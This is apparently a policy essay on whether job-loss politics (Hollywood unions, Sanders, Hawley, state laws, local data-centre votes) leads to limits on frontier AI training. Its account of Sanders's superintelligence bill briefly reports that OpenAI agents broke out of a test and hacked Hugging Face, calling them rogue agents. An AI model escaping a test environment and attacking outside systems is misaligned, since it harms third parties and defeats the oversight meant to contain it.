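In September 2024 SAG-AFTRA asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from frontier models. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan before training began and a way to shut the model down. They could also have been liable if their model caused a disaster and they had not taken proper precautions, according to *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign* (2024). Unlike any of the Hollywood contracts, the bill would have put duties on the companies that train models, though it would not have capped the size of those models.

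The union's stated reason for backing SB 1047, given by its lobbyist, Shane Gusman, was that people had used AI to make fake pornographic images of members, which has little to do with jobs. He called the bill "a measured first step". But it would have done little about such images, which people can make with small, cheap models. The bill's supporters inside AI companies were worried instead about biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

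More than 120 actors and producers signed a separate letter that was closer to the safety advocates' case. They acknowledged that serious threats from AI had once been science fiction, and argued that the bill was meant to protect everyone, not only artists. The signers included Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and the leaders of SAG-AFTRA (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not anyone was using a model in a risky setting. SAG-AFTRA says he had visited its headquarters earlier that month to sign two bills that protect performers, living and dead, from unauthorised digital replicas. He also signed AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. In a letter published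 by NAVA (2024), the voice actors' association, a coalition had asked him to sign both AB 2013 and SB 1047.

Creative workers got the laws on likeness and disclosure but not the one on frontier models. The alliance gave SB 1047 publicity that few safety groups could have attracted on their own. But the actors' union joined only after the legislature had passed the bill, when it needed only the governor's signature, and he could please actors by signing other bills. He vetoed it and then asked a group of experts for advice, and their recommendations became the basis of SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025, according to Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025). It is hard to tell whether the actors' support influenced that law.

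### Why these workers had power, and who shares it

Michigan Public (2023) reported that the writers' strike brought much of the entertainment industry to a halt. Fran Drescher, then president of SAG-AFTRA, said the actors' strike gave negotiators the leverage to win more than $1 billion in gains, according to Next TV's *SAG-AFTRA Ratifies Pact With Studios With 78% of Vote*. It also helped that all the major studios bargain together and accepted the same limits, so none had to fear that a major rival would save money by ignoring the rules. A law firm that promised to keep its junior staff would have no such assurance about its competitors.

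Film actors' fame also gives them easy access to reporters and politicians. And the law gives actors and writers protections that most employees lack. California requires performers' consent for digital replicas, and American copyright protects only what humans create. A studio that released a film with an AI-written script might not be able to stop others from copying the script, so it has its own reason to employ writers. An insurance company doesn't need to stop others from copying its claims letters, so it lacks this reason to keep the people who write them.

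Other workers have some of these advantages but rarely all of them. Nurses can disrupt a hospital and have the public's sympathy, but they don't own their methods of care. A call-centre worker's employer usually owns the recordings of her calls and may use them to train her replacement. Illustrators own their pictures, but most are freelancers, and American competition law generally stops freelancers from bargaining together over prices. They therefore have to rely more on lawsuits and new laws. For example, an association of concept artists co-sponsored AB 412.

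Writers have presented their AI terms as a model for other industries, according to LAist's *Writers Say AI Terms in WGA Deal Set Guardrails for the Industry*. The rule about rewriting would suit translators, whose clients often pay them less to correct a machine's translation than to translate from scratch. But translators would need enough bargaining power to win it.

Even Hollywood's unions may lose power. Strikes work because studios can't yet make most films without actors and writers. Both unions agreed to four-year contracts instead of the usual three, so they will not renegotiate their AI terms until 2030, when studios may need their members less.

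## What populist politicians of left and right propose

In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders responded to AI by proposing a shorter working week and a tax on robots. By September 2026 he wanted prison sentences of up to 20 years for people who build superintelligence. No other American politician has moved so clearly from proposals about jobs to proposing a limit on frontier training. Several prominent Republicans share his hostility to AI companies, but most of their proposals concern chatbots, data centres or employers.

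### How Sanders got from jobs to data centres

Sanders is the most senior minority-party member of the Senate HELP Committee, which deals with labour. His staff's report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The staff got this number by asking ChatGPT to go through the federal government's job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do. The report put the losses at 89 per cent of fast-food and counter workers, 64 per cent of accountants and 40 per cent of registered nurses.

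A chatbot's guess about tasks is poor evidence of how many people will lose their jobs. AI might write up a nurse's notes, but she would still have just as many patients to look after. The staff admitted that the analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT" and that nobody knew what would happen. When Sanders cited the number in the Senate the following February, he called the report "well-researched" and did not mention ChatGPT, according to the *Congressional Record*.

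The report's remedies would share out work and money. They include a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, the robot tax, and rules requiring large companies to give workers at least 20 per cent of their stock and 45 per cent of the seats on their boards. None would restrict what AI companies train. Even a forecast of 100 million lost jobs led at first only to proposals for job protection and compensation.

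Sanders called for a halt to data-centre construction two months later. In a video quoted by WCBM (2025), he asked how people would survive without an income and said a moratorium would "give democracy a chance to catch up". He made a similar case on CNN on 28 December. *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* (Bowden) quotes him asking of the billionaires behind AI, "What are they gonna do when people have no jobs?" He also complained about electricity bills, but his argument was mainly about jobs.

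This is the best evidence in his record that anger over jobs can lead to a demand for slower AI. But Sanders took the idea of a moratorium from environmental groups. They had already called for one, and he was the first lawmaker to back them, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Without their campaign, he might have proposed only the shorter work week and the robot tax.

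### What the two bills would stop

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their moratorium bill on 25 March 2026. The U.S. Senate draft, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have the high-powered racks or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Companies would have to stop building new sites and upgrading existing ones, even if work had already begun.

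The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that met several conditions and expressly ended it:

- The federal government would have to approve AI products as safe before their release.
- Policies would have to be in place to prevent AI from displacing workers and to share the industry's wealth with the public.
- New data centres could not raise household bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies.
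- Local communities could reject a data centre, and those that went ahead would have to create union jobs.

The condition on displacement ties job protection to the pace of AI more directly than anything the unions have proposed. If the bill passed, AI companies that wanted more computing power would have a reason to support laws protecting workers. But construction could resume once Congress had met all the conditions, and frontier training could grow with it. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without protecting anyone's job.

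Companies could keep training models in their existing data centres. They might give training a larger share of their chips and serve fewer customers. The bill would therefore slow the growth of frontier training without capping it. The energy secretary could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines or prison terms.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The European Union's AI Act uses the same number to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. In his February speech, Sanders said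 the most advanced models would soon need 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times as many, so the pause would easily cover frontier training.

The bill's sponsors changed how they described superintelligence during September. An early summary from Sanders and Casar described it as AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The later release, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes it as AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains". Under the second wording, the bill would permit a system about as capable as a person but would still ban any system able to disempower humanity.

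The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly by appointing people who would write weak rules. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, Roll Call reports. The bill would ban systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to deceive people. Chatbots can already deceive people, so the ban's reach would depend heavily on how the department defined deception.

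| | Data-centre bill, March 2026 | Superintelligence bill, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Superintelligence, and for a time all development of advanced AI |
| For how long | Until Congress passes the required laws and ends the halt | Permanently for superintelligence; until a new department sets rules for the rest |
| Penalties | No fines or prison terms | Up to 20 years in prison, and forced closure of companies |
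| Other countries | No AI hardware exports to countries without comparable laws | International agreements and export controls |
| Jobs | Preventing displacement is a condition for ending the halt | Absent from the sponsors' summary |

The sponsors call forced closure the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that a company would lose its charter and have to dissolve. That would deter a firm worth hundreds of billions of dollars much more than the dockworkers' $10,000 a day.

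### Did jobs lead Sanders to the ban?

Sanders worried about losing control of AI well before he proposed to ban superintelligence. In his Guardian essay *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he already expressed a "very real fear" that AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. In February 2026, he gave three reasons for a moratorium in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*. He began with land, water and electricity, then turned to jobs and finally to AI escaping human control.

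Two days later he spent far more of a Senate speech on jobs than on extinction. He also said that researchers in California and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, had warned him about losing control of the technology. He therefore seems to have taken the safety argument partly from people who made it to him in person, and he did not present it as a consequence of unemployment.

The March bill combined arguments about job losses and safety. Its first list of findings includes ten warnings from prominent people, six of them at least partly about machines replacing workers. The second list, which quotes calls for regulation or a pause, is mostly about safety. In the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Ocasio-Cortez gave other reasons, including surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills, and did not mention jobs.

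In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. In August, Sanders wrote to AI companies asking them to pause development, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development*. On 3 September, he and Casar announced a plan to ban artificial superintelligence. The announcement from Sen. Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the rogue agents, the danger of new biological weapons and the companies' broken promises to stop if their models became unsafe, but does not mention jobs.

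Bernie Sanders raised job losses again in his Senate speech of 2 December, in which he called AI a national emergency. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that he began with the possible loss of "many millions of jobs" but said his greatest concern was the future of the human race. His other examples were mostly about security and included disruptions to air travel and banking and an outage of a classified communications system at the National Security Agency, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He asked Congress to pass the superintelligence bill, which he plans to reintroduce in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

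Concern about job losses helped bring Sanders to the idea of slowing AI, but the July incidents seem to have prompted him to target training itself. This is closer to the accident leveraging that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe than to Sterri and Skjelbred's plan. His earlier campaign may still have helped, because by July he had spent seven months arguing for a moratorium, so a pause was a smaller step for him than for a senator who had never questioned the industry.

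The complaint that a few billionaires are deciding everyone's future recurs in all these stages. Sanders made it in nearly the same words to defend workers in December 2025 and to defend the human race in September 2026. His supporters could therefore move from one cause to the other and still blame the same people.

Sanders has also kept the causes separate in his legislation. In June, between the two bills, he proposed a wealth fund that would pay the public from a tax on AI companies' stock. He offers compensation for the economic harm and a training limit for the danger, so a voter who cares only about the economic harm could support the fund and ignore the ban. In December, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*, he said 70 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their communities and 81 per cent thought Congress was doing too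 little to regulate AI, but neither figure measures support for banning superintelligence.

### Republicans who break with the White House

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri sounds most like Sanders on work. At the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, he argued that AI was enriching a small elite at the expense of working people. That autumn he introduced three AI bills, each with a Democrat.

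The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, co-sponsored by Mark Warner of Virginia, would require large companies to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off and how many jobs they had left unfilled because of AI. This could make the unfilled jobs visible to the public, but employers would still decide which losses to attribute to AI, and the bill would not prevent layoffs.

Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, co-sponsored by Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, comes closest to regulating frontier training. Developers could still train models of any size, but they could not release the most advanced ones without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme. A company that broke this rule would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would assess dangers such as loss of control, along with harms such as a significant erosion of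 healthy labour markets. The bill therefore links jobs to frontier models, as Sanders's moratorium does, but testing a model for its effect on jobs would not stop employers from using it to replace workers.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has included an evaluation programme with the same name in her own bill. Her office says the programme would collect data on the likelihood of "loss-of-control" and other incidents. Much of the rest of the bill concerns children, including new duties for companies that offer chatbots and AI companions.

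Hawley's third bill, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors. One of its co-sponsors, Senator Katie Britt of Alabama, appeared on the same CNN programme as Sanders in December 2025. Inquisitr's *Bernie Sanders On AI* (2025) reports that she described parents whose children had talked to chatbots about suicide, and called for criminal liability for the companies. Sanders agreed that Congress should study AI's effect on children's mental health, but he wanted a halt to data centres, while she wanted safer chatbots.

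Steve Bannon, chief strategist in Trump's first White House, has gone further than any of these senators. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI would devastate entry-level office jobs for people under 30 and that this would be a major issue in the 2028 election. That October he signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. The concerns listed in the statement include people becoming economically obsolete and human extinction. A campaign to limit AI training because of job losses would need supporters who both expect those losses and want to restrict development. Bannon does both, but he holds no office and so cannot vote on a bill.

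In December 2025 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed that the state give parents more control over chatbots, let local governments refuse large data centres and stop utilities from passing the centres' costs on to residents. When Trump moved against state AI laws that month, DeSantis objected that an executive order could not override a state legislature. His proposals could make data centres harder to build in Florida, but a company could train the same model in Texas.

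The main proposals fall into four groups.

| Politician | Frontier developers | Employers | Chatbots | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI | 32-hour week; robot tax | Study of effects on children | National halt |
| Casar | Same bill as Sanders | – | – | – |
| Ocasio-Cortez | Approval of AI products before release | – | – | National halt |
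| Hawley | Tests before release | Reports of AI layoffs | No companions for minors | – |
| Blackburn | Federal evaluation | – | Duties to protect children | – |
| Bannon | Ban on superintelligence | – | – | Opposes them |
| DeSantis | – | – | More parental control | Local right to refuse |

### Trump's opposition

Trump responded to calls for a ban by saying the United States should build superintelligence first. According to Common Dreams, he told the United Nations in September 2026 that "We will only encourage superintelligence" and that he would not "rein it in". Common Dreams noted that he did not seem to know the word's technical meaning, so he may have been defending AI in general. Either way, he would be unlikely to sign the bill from Sanders and Casar.

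His administration has also tried to stop states from restricting AI on their own. The order he signed in December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge such state laws, WCBM reported. In 2026 he moved some way towards oversight. In June he created a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, and he later announced plans for an "AI Force" and an AI czar, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. None of these measures would force a company to slow down.

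Trump has shown interest in public stakes in AI companies, and his administration took a stake of almost 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. A government that owns shares in an industry gains when that industry grows, so this kind of populism gives him another reason to keep AI training going.

### What the alliance has won

The populists' biggest joint victory came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. Blackburn led the effort with a Democrat, Maria Cantwell. The vote preserved states' power to regulate AI but did not itself restrict any company, and senators who disagreed about what state laws should contain could all support it. In December, Trump then targeted those laws by executive order.

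The proposals to slow AI have attracted far less support. Sanders was the only sponsor listed when the U.S. Senate received his moratorium bill and referred it to the Commerce Committee. Progressive House members such as Maxwell Frost and Pramila Jayapal backed the idea, but Fortune (2026) reported that most lawmakers of both parties had rejected it. The superintelligence bill began with two progressive sponsors, who said Democrats should make it a priority if they won control of Congress. That pitch might attract Democrats, but it gives Republicans little reason to support the bill.

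Left and right agree most readily about data centres. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) says Sanders and Bannon have found common cause against them. Common Dreams reported that politicians from both parties in Michigan were opposing construction by December 2025. A rural conservative who objects to a data centre's noise and a socialist who objects to its owner can vote for the same local moratorium, but they have much less reason to agree on a 32-hour week or a new federal department.

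Safety may be a better basis for cooperation in Congress than jobs. After the rogue-agent incidents, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, ExecutiveGov reports. They did not ask for a halt. The Alliance for Secure AI, led by the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Similarly, in the AI Policy Institute's poll, most supporters of a ban seemed to prefer strict standards when they could choose them.

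### Campaign money and China

Politicians who want to restrict AI can expect well-funded opponents. Sanders, a critic of the industry, says in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* that it has spent more than $185 million to prevent regulation. The stated purpose is his description, but the money is real. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

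AI companies disagree about regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The money could help candidates who want tests or transparency rules. It might also help some who want a slowdown, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he favours trying one if other countries slow down too.

Spending on this scale could have the most effect on issues that voters care little about. Most voters rank many other issues above AI, so a House member who endorsed a pause might gain few votes and attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. Advertising is less likely to change voters' minds about a data centre near their homes. Job losses could become equally visible, which is the best reason to think anger over them would make politicians more willing to risk endorsing a pause. So far, that risk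 has been easier for Sanders, who has a safe seat and a national following, than it would be for a House member in a close race.

Competition with China divides the populists more deeply. In February Sanders rejected the race, saying nobody should want to be first to eliminate millions of jobs or build an AI that destroys the planet. His March bill would press other countries to pass comparable laws on safety, workers and the environment by banning exports of American hardware to those without them. Few if any countries have laws that meet all its conditions, so the ban would at first hit allies as well as China. It could also push other governments to develop their own chips.

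In January 2025 Hawley introduced a bill to separate American AI development from China's, because he wanted the United States to stay ahead. But an enforceable limit on training would require the two countries to share information and inspect each other's data centres. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Populists on the right can attack AI companies for harming workers and children without answering that objection, since a rule about chatbots does not obviously help China, but they would have to answer it if they supported a limit on training.

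### Britain and South Korea

British politicians have also warned that AI threatens jobs, but have mainly responded with offers of help. In his Mansion House speech in January 2026, London's Labour mayor, Sadiq Khan, said AI could become a "weapon of mass destruction of jobs". He announced free AI training for Londoners and a taskforce on the future of work. Two months earlier, a British research foundation had estimated that up to 3 million jobs could be at risk within ten years, Bowden reports. ControlAI won parliamentary support for AI safety measures through a separate campaign about the risk of extinction. In December, Sanders quoted Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, on AI-assisted cyberattacks rather than jobs.

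South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has championed a basic income and other populist economic policies, but he did not side with Hyundai's union when it resisted robots. In January 2026 the union said that no humanoid robot could enter the company's factories without its agreement. Lee responded that society could not avoid the change and had to adapt quickly. His government wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

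These two countries are too few to show that Sanders's path is uniquely American, but they suggest that alarm about jobs doesn't always produce a politician who wants AI slowed, even where the alarm is strong or the president is a left-wing populist. Their leaders also have less frontier training to restrict than American politicians do. A Korean politician who wanted to slow OpenAI would have to persuade the US government, while a British one would have more influence over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

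## What laws, contracts and local votes have restricted so far

Congress has not passed any of the AI bills that Sanders and Hawley have proposed, so most new American limits come from states, towns and union contracts. Rules meant to protect jobs restrict employers. AI developers face laws meant to prevent catastrophe, and local votes on data centres restrict anyone who wants to build one. These votes come closer to slowing frontier training than any rule about layoffs does, but fear for jobs was not the main reason people voted for the restrictions.

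The table lists the main measures from 2025 and 2026, including two that governors vetoed and one that Congress has not passed.

| Measure | What it restricts | Who pushed for it | Stated reason | Is frontier training touched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices, from March 2025 | Nothing, but employers must say whether automation contributed | Governor Kathy Hochul | Measuring AI's effect on jobs | No |
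| Warner and Hawley's reporting bill, not passed | Nothing, but large companies must report AI layoffs and unfilled jobs | A Democratic and a Republican senator | Measuring AI's effect on jobs | No |
| California SB 7, vetoed October 2025 | Firing or disciplining workers by software alone | The state's union federation | Human oversight | No |
| California law, September 2026 | Firing decisions made by AI alone | Unions | Human oversight | No |
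| Oregon HB 2748, 2025 | AI that uses the title of nurse | Nurses | Patients should know who is treating them | No |
| Illinois HB 1806, August 2025 | AI that provides therapy | Social workers and other therapists | Patient safety | No |
| Maine LD 307, vetoed April 2026 | New data centres of 20 megawatts or more, until November 2027 | State legislators | Effects on power and the environment | Indirectly |
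| Local data-centre votes, 2026 | Mostly large data centres | Residents in more than half of cases | Electricity, water, noise and land | Indirectly |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | Nothing, but developers must publish safety plans and report incidents | AI safety groups | Catastrophic risk | Yes, without a limit |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Nothing, but similar duties apply | AI safety groups | Catastrophic risk | Yes, without a limit |

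### Rules for employers

Large employers in New York must warn the state before a mass layoff, and the form now includes a question about whether automation contributed. Employers that answer yes can still go ahead with the layoffs. The national reporting bill from Warner and Hawley would also allow this.

California's SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers about software that helps make decisions about them. It would also have stopped employers from relying on software alone to fire or discipline anyone. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it would burden businesses that used even harmless tools. Eleven months later, California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. The ban still lets a company replace 200 call-centre staff with AI if a manager makes the decision.

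Rules for particular professions go further because some reserve tasks for people. Illinois bars companies from offering therapy by chatbot, though licensed therapists can use AI for paperwork. Oregon's narrower law bars the title "nurse" for AI systems but doesn't stop hospitals from giving them some of a nurse's tasks. In both states, supporters mainly cited patients' interests, which persuade more legislators than a profession's interest in its own jobs.

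Truck drivers sought more direct protection for their jobs but did not get it. The Teamsters union twice persuaded California's legislature to pass bills requiring a trained person in heavy self-driving trucks. Governor Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024, saying that state regulators could already keep the trucks safe.

### Laws for AI developers

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in Sanders's bill. A developer of such a model with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain how it assessed each new model before releasing it. It has 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state, and much less if lives are in immediate danger. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law does not limit how large a model a company may train, and a company may be able to comply by publishing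 a weak plan and following it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois' SB 315 also applies to frontier developers but does not cap training.

Unions did not lead these campaigns. SB 53's sponsors were Encode and the Secure AI Project, which both work on AI safety, and Economic Security California Action, whose parent movement is best known for supporting a guaranteed income. The law also includes plans for a public computing cluster, which would add to the supply of computing power. It borrows one measure from labour law, whistleblower protection for AI company employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it does nothing for people whose jobs those companies' models might take.

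The two campaigns have therefore produced separate sets of laws. Labour has won rules for firms that use AI, and safety groups have won disclosure rules for firms that build it. Neither has won a limit on training. It would be unfair to blame this only on the narrowness of job politics, because safety groups asked for duties on developers directly and also had to settle for much less than a limit.

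### Why job protection stops short of training

A worker who loses her hours to a chatbot knows which manager cut them, but she has probably never dealt with the company that trained the model. If she complains, she will complain to her employer, who, unlike OpenAI, can restore her hours.

Unions and legislators can also use existing labor and licensing laws. Federal law has required many employers to bargain with unions since 1935 and to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs since 1988. States license nurses and therapists. A legislator who wants to address AI's effect on jobs can add a question to a layoff form or a line to a licensing law, and an existing agency will enforce it. No American state had a comparable law for frontier training until SB 53, so safety groups had to persuade legislators to create one.

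Workplace rules also protect people who know they are protected. The booksellers in Washington can read the clause that protects their jobs, and their union can point to it when asking for dues. If a training limit kept a later model from replacing accountants, no accountant would know that the limit had saved her job. Most of the people who benefited would not belong to a union, and many would live abroad.

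A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so a union could bargain directly over the training of AI models only if it represented an AI company's staff. To slow it, those staff would have to ask for less of the work they are paid to do.

These reasons explain what happens when workers bargain for themselves. A politician could still direct their anger at AI developers, as Sanders has tried to do, but would have to persuade them to focus on a developer whose next model might hurt them later rather than on the employer who can help them now.

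### The warning about deployment bans

Sterri and Skjelbred think that restricting the use of AI could leave humanity in more danger. They expect a ban on deployment to have weak popular support and to be temporary at best. Investors could keep funding research while they looked for ways around the ban or tried to turn public opinion against it. Each new model would be more useful than the last, so the temptation to lift the ban would grow. When a government lifted it, companies could release much stronger, little-tested models all at once.

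Sterri and Skjelbred's warning about a sudden release applies much more to a general ban on AI at work than to the rules that states have passed. If Illinois repealed its therapy law in 2031, clinics there could suddenly use much better models, but people elsewhere would have used those models for years, and the developers would know a good deal about how they fail. The release they fear would require a ban covering most uses in most large economies, and no legislature has come close to passing one.

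The first part of the warning applies even to narrow rules. Developers can keep training models while employers and unions argue about who may approve a dismissal. They can also keep using new models internally, including to help build the next ones. Safety advocates who use up their political support on workplace rules would have to hope that those rules slow training in some other way.

### Would workplace rules starve training of money?

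One reply is that if employers could not replace staff with AI, they would buy less of it, and developers would have less to spend on training. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves partly support this reply. In answering the objection that job losses will come too late, they argue that frontier models need enormous investment, which will stop unless companies keep launching profitable products. But they also expect investors to fund research throughout a deployment ban.

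Both claims can be true if investors' decisions depend on how long they expect a ban to last. An investor who expects a government to lift it in two years may pay to have the best model ready by then, while one who expects it to last twenty will probably put the money elsewhere. A workplace rule would then slow training mostly by changing what investors expect, and much less by preventing sales this year.

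An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Assume that:

- a developer spends $100 a year, of which $60 comes from customers and $40 from investors
- it makes half its sales in the United States
- two-thirds of its sales in every country are to businesses
- 30 per cent of what American businesses pay is for AI to do work that staff would otherwise do
- any loss of money cuts training in the same proportion as everything else
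- the developer's budget would otherwise triple every year, and goes on tripling from the lower level after a cut.

American sales are then $30, including $20 to businesses. A rule that stopped every American employer from replacing staff with AI would remove 30 per cent of that $20, or $6. If investors ignored the rule, the developer would lose 6 per cent of its budget. The lost $6 is a tenth of the developer's $60 in total sales, so if investors cut their funding by the same proportion, they would withhold another $4.

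The delay in the last column is the time the developer's budget would need to grow back to what it would have been without the cut. After a 10 per cent cut, the budget must grow by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If the budget triples each year, that takes about five weeks.

| Invented rule | Lost sales | Lost investment | Total cut | Delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No replacing staff in the US; investors ignore it | $6 | $0 | 6% | 3 weeks |
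| The same rule; investors cut in proportion | $6 | $4 | 10% | 5 weeks |
| No business use at all in the US; investors cut in proportion | $20 | $13 | 33% | 4 months |
| No business use anywhere; investors cut in proportion | $40 | $27 | 67% | 1 year |

On these assumptions, even a strict American rule against replacing staff with AI would delay training by only a few weeks, because foreign customers, consumers and investors would keep paying. A year's delay would require a worldwide ban on all business use of AI, which would be at least as hard to negotiate as a limit on training. The last two rows probably understate the delay, since a company that had lost most of its market would not keep tripling its budget.

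The result depends most on how investors react. If the modest rule in the first row frightened all of them away, the developer would lose $46 instead of $6, and the delay would be nearly seven months. That could happen if they saw the rule as the first of many. But they might welcome the rule if it calmed voters who would otherwise demand something stricter.

The example also leaves out a shortage of computing power that weakens the argument. In November 2026, AI companies could not get enough of it to meet demand, according to *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. A company with more customers than it can serve may be able to replace sales lost to a rule. It could also use the chips that had served the lost customers to train its next model.

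The laws in force today are much weaker than any rule in the example. California's ban on firing by AI alone barely reduces sales of AI software, because an employer can keep using it and have a manager approve its advice. Investors may not have noticed Oregon's rule about nurses, but they have noticed the fight over data centres, which threatens the supply of computing power.

### How the data-centre votes came out

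On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres, and nearly all the results went against the industry. J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted 40 of 41 against it, Cameron reports. A month later Sanders told the Senate that voters in "46 out of 47 communities" had imposed a moratorium or limited construction, according to Yeni Şafak.

The two counts cover different periods. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) lists 41 measures on 3 November, six that voters had decided earlier in the year and three still to come. All six earlier votes favoured limits (Common Dreams, *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities*, 2026). Adding them to J.P. Morgan's 40 of 41 gives 46 of 47, the same total that the election tracker Ballotpedia published on 4 November (Chen, *Election results 2026*, 2026).

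Sanders's wording is slightly wrong, because the 47 were measures, not communities. Ohio had 21 measures on 3 November, but only 18 communities voted. Wilmington accounts for the difference. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that about 80 per cent of voters there rejected each of four zoning changes. The 47 measures therefore came from at most 44 communities.

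Not all of the 46 results imposed a limit, because Ballotpedia (2026) also counts a vote as favouring limits when people reject a measure that would have helped development. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures on 3 November that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them. The other 13 of the 40 must have been rejections, which leave a community's existing rules in place. Several measures in Illinois were only advisory. In Harwood, North Dakota, the one exception, voters rejected an extra review for some industrial projects, which wasn't a vote for a particular data centre.

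Other totals differ because trackers include different measures. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) covers only measures whose question is about data centres, and listed 44 before the vote. Truthdig's opinion article *Schumer Gives Trump a Legislative Victory* says the industry lost 52 of 53 votes but doesn't explain the figure. In every count, the industry won exactly one vote.

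### What the measures stop

Only five of the 27 approved measures were full bans, and twelve were partial bans. Headlines such as The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which says all ten states voted to ban data centres, are therefore exaggerated. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that many measures apply only to sites above 25 megawatts and some last 180 days. In Kansas, Ottawa considered a ten-year ban on large sites, while Emporia and El Dorado set their limits at 10 megawatts or 100,000 gallons of water a day.

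With a 25-megawatt cap, residents who wanted to protect their electricity supply have excluded the kind of site that companies build for their largest models. Thresholds of this size allow what the public thinks of as a normal data centre but block giant campuses, according to the National Law Review. A single large site can use about 1 gigawatt, or 40 times the cap, according to The Week's *The data center backlash* (2026).

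Companies can adapt to local restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their largest projects face delays. They could serve customers from the small sites and keep more of the large ones for training. Companies can also build in the next county, and state law often protects projects already approved.

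Moving a data center project is harder when a whole state blocks construction. Texas, Georgia and Ohio have more than 40 per cent of planned American capacity, according to an estimate quoted in the Hindustan Times. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, wants a pause until legislators write new rules. Her predecessor had already suspended approvals, so she may only need to leave his order in place, an investment adviser told CBS News (*Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*). Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has promised a pause by executive order, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the order would survive in court.

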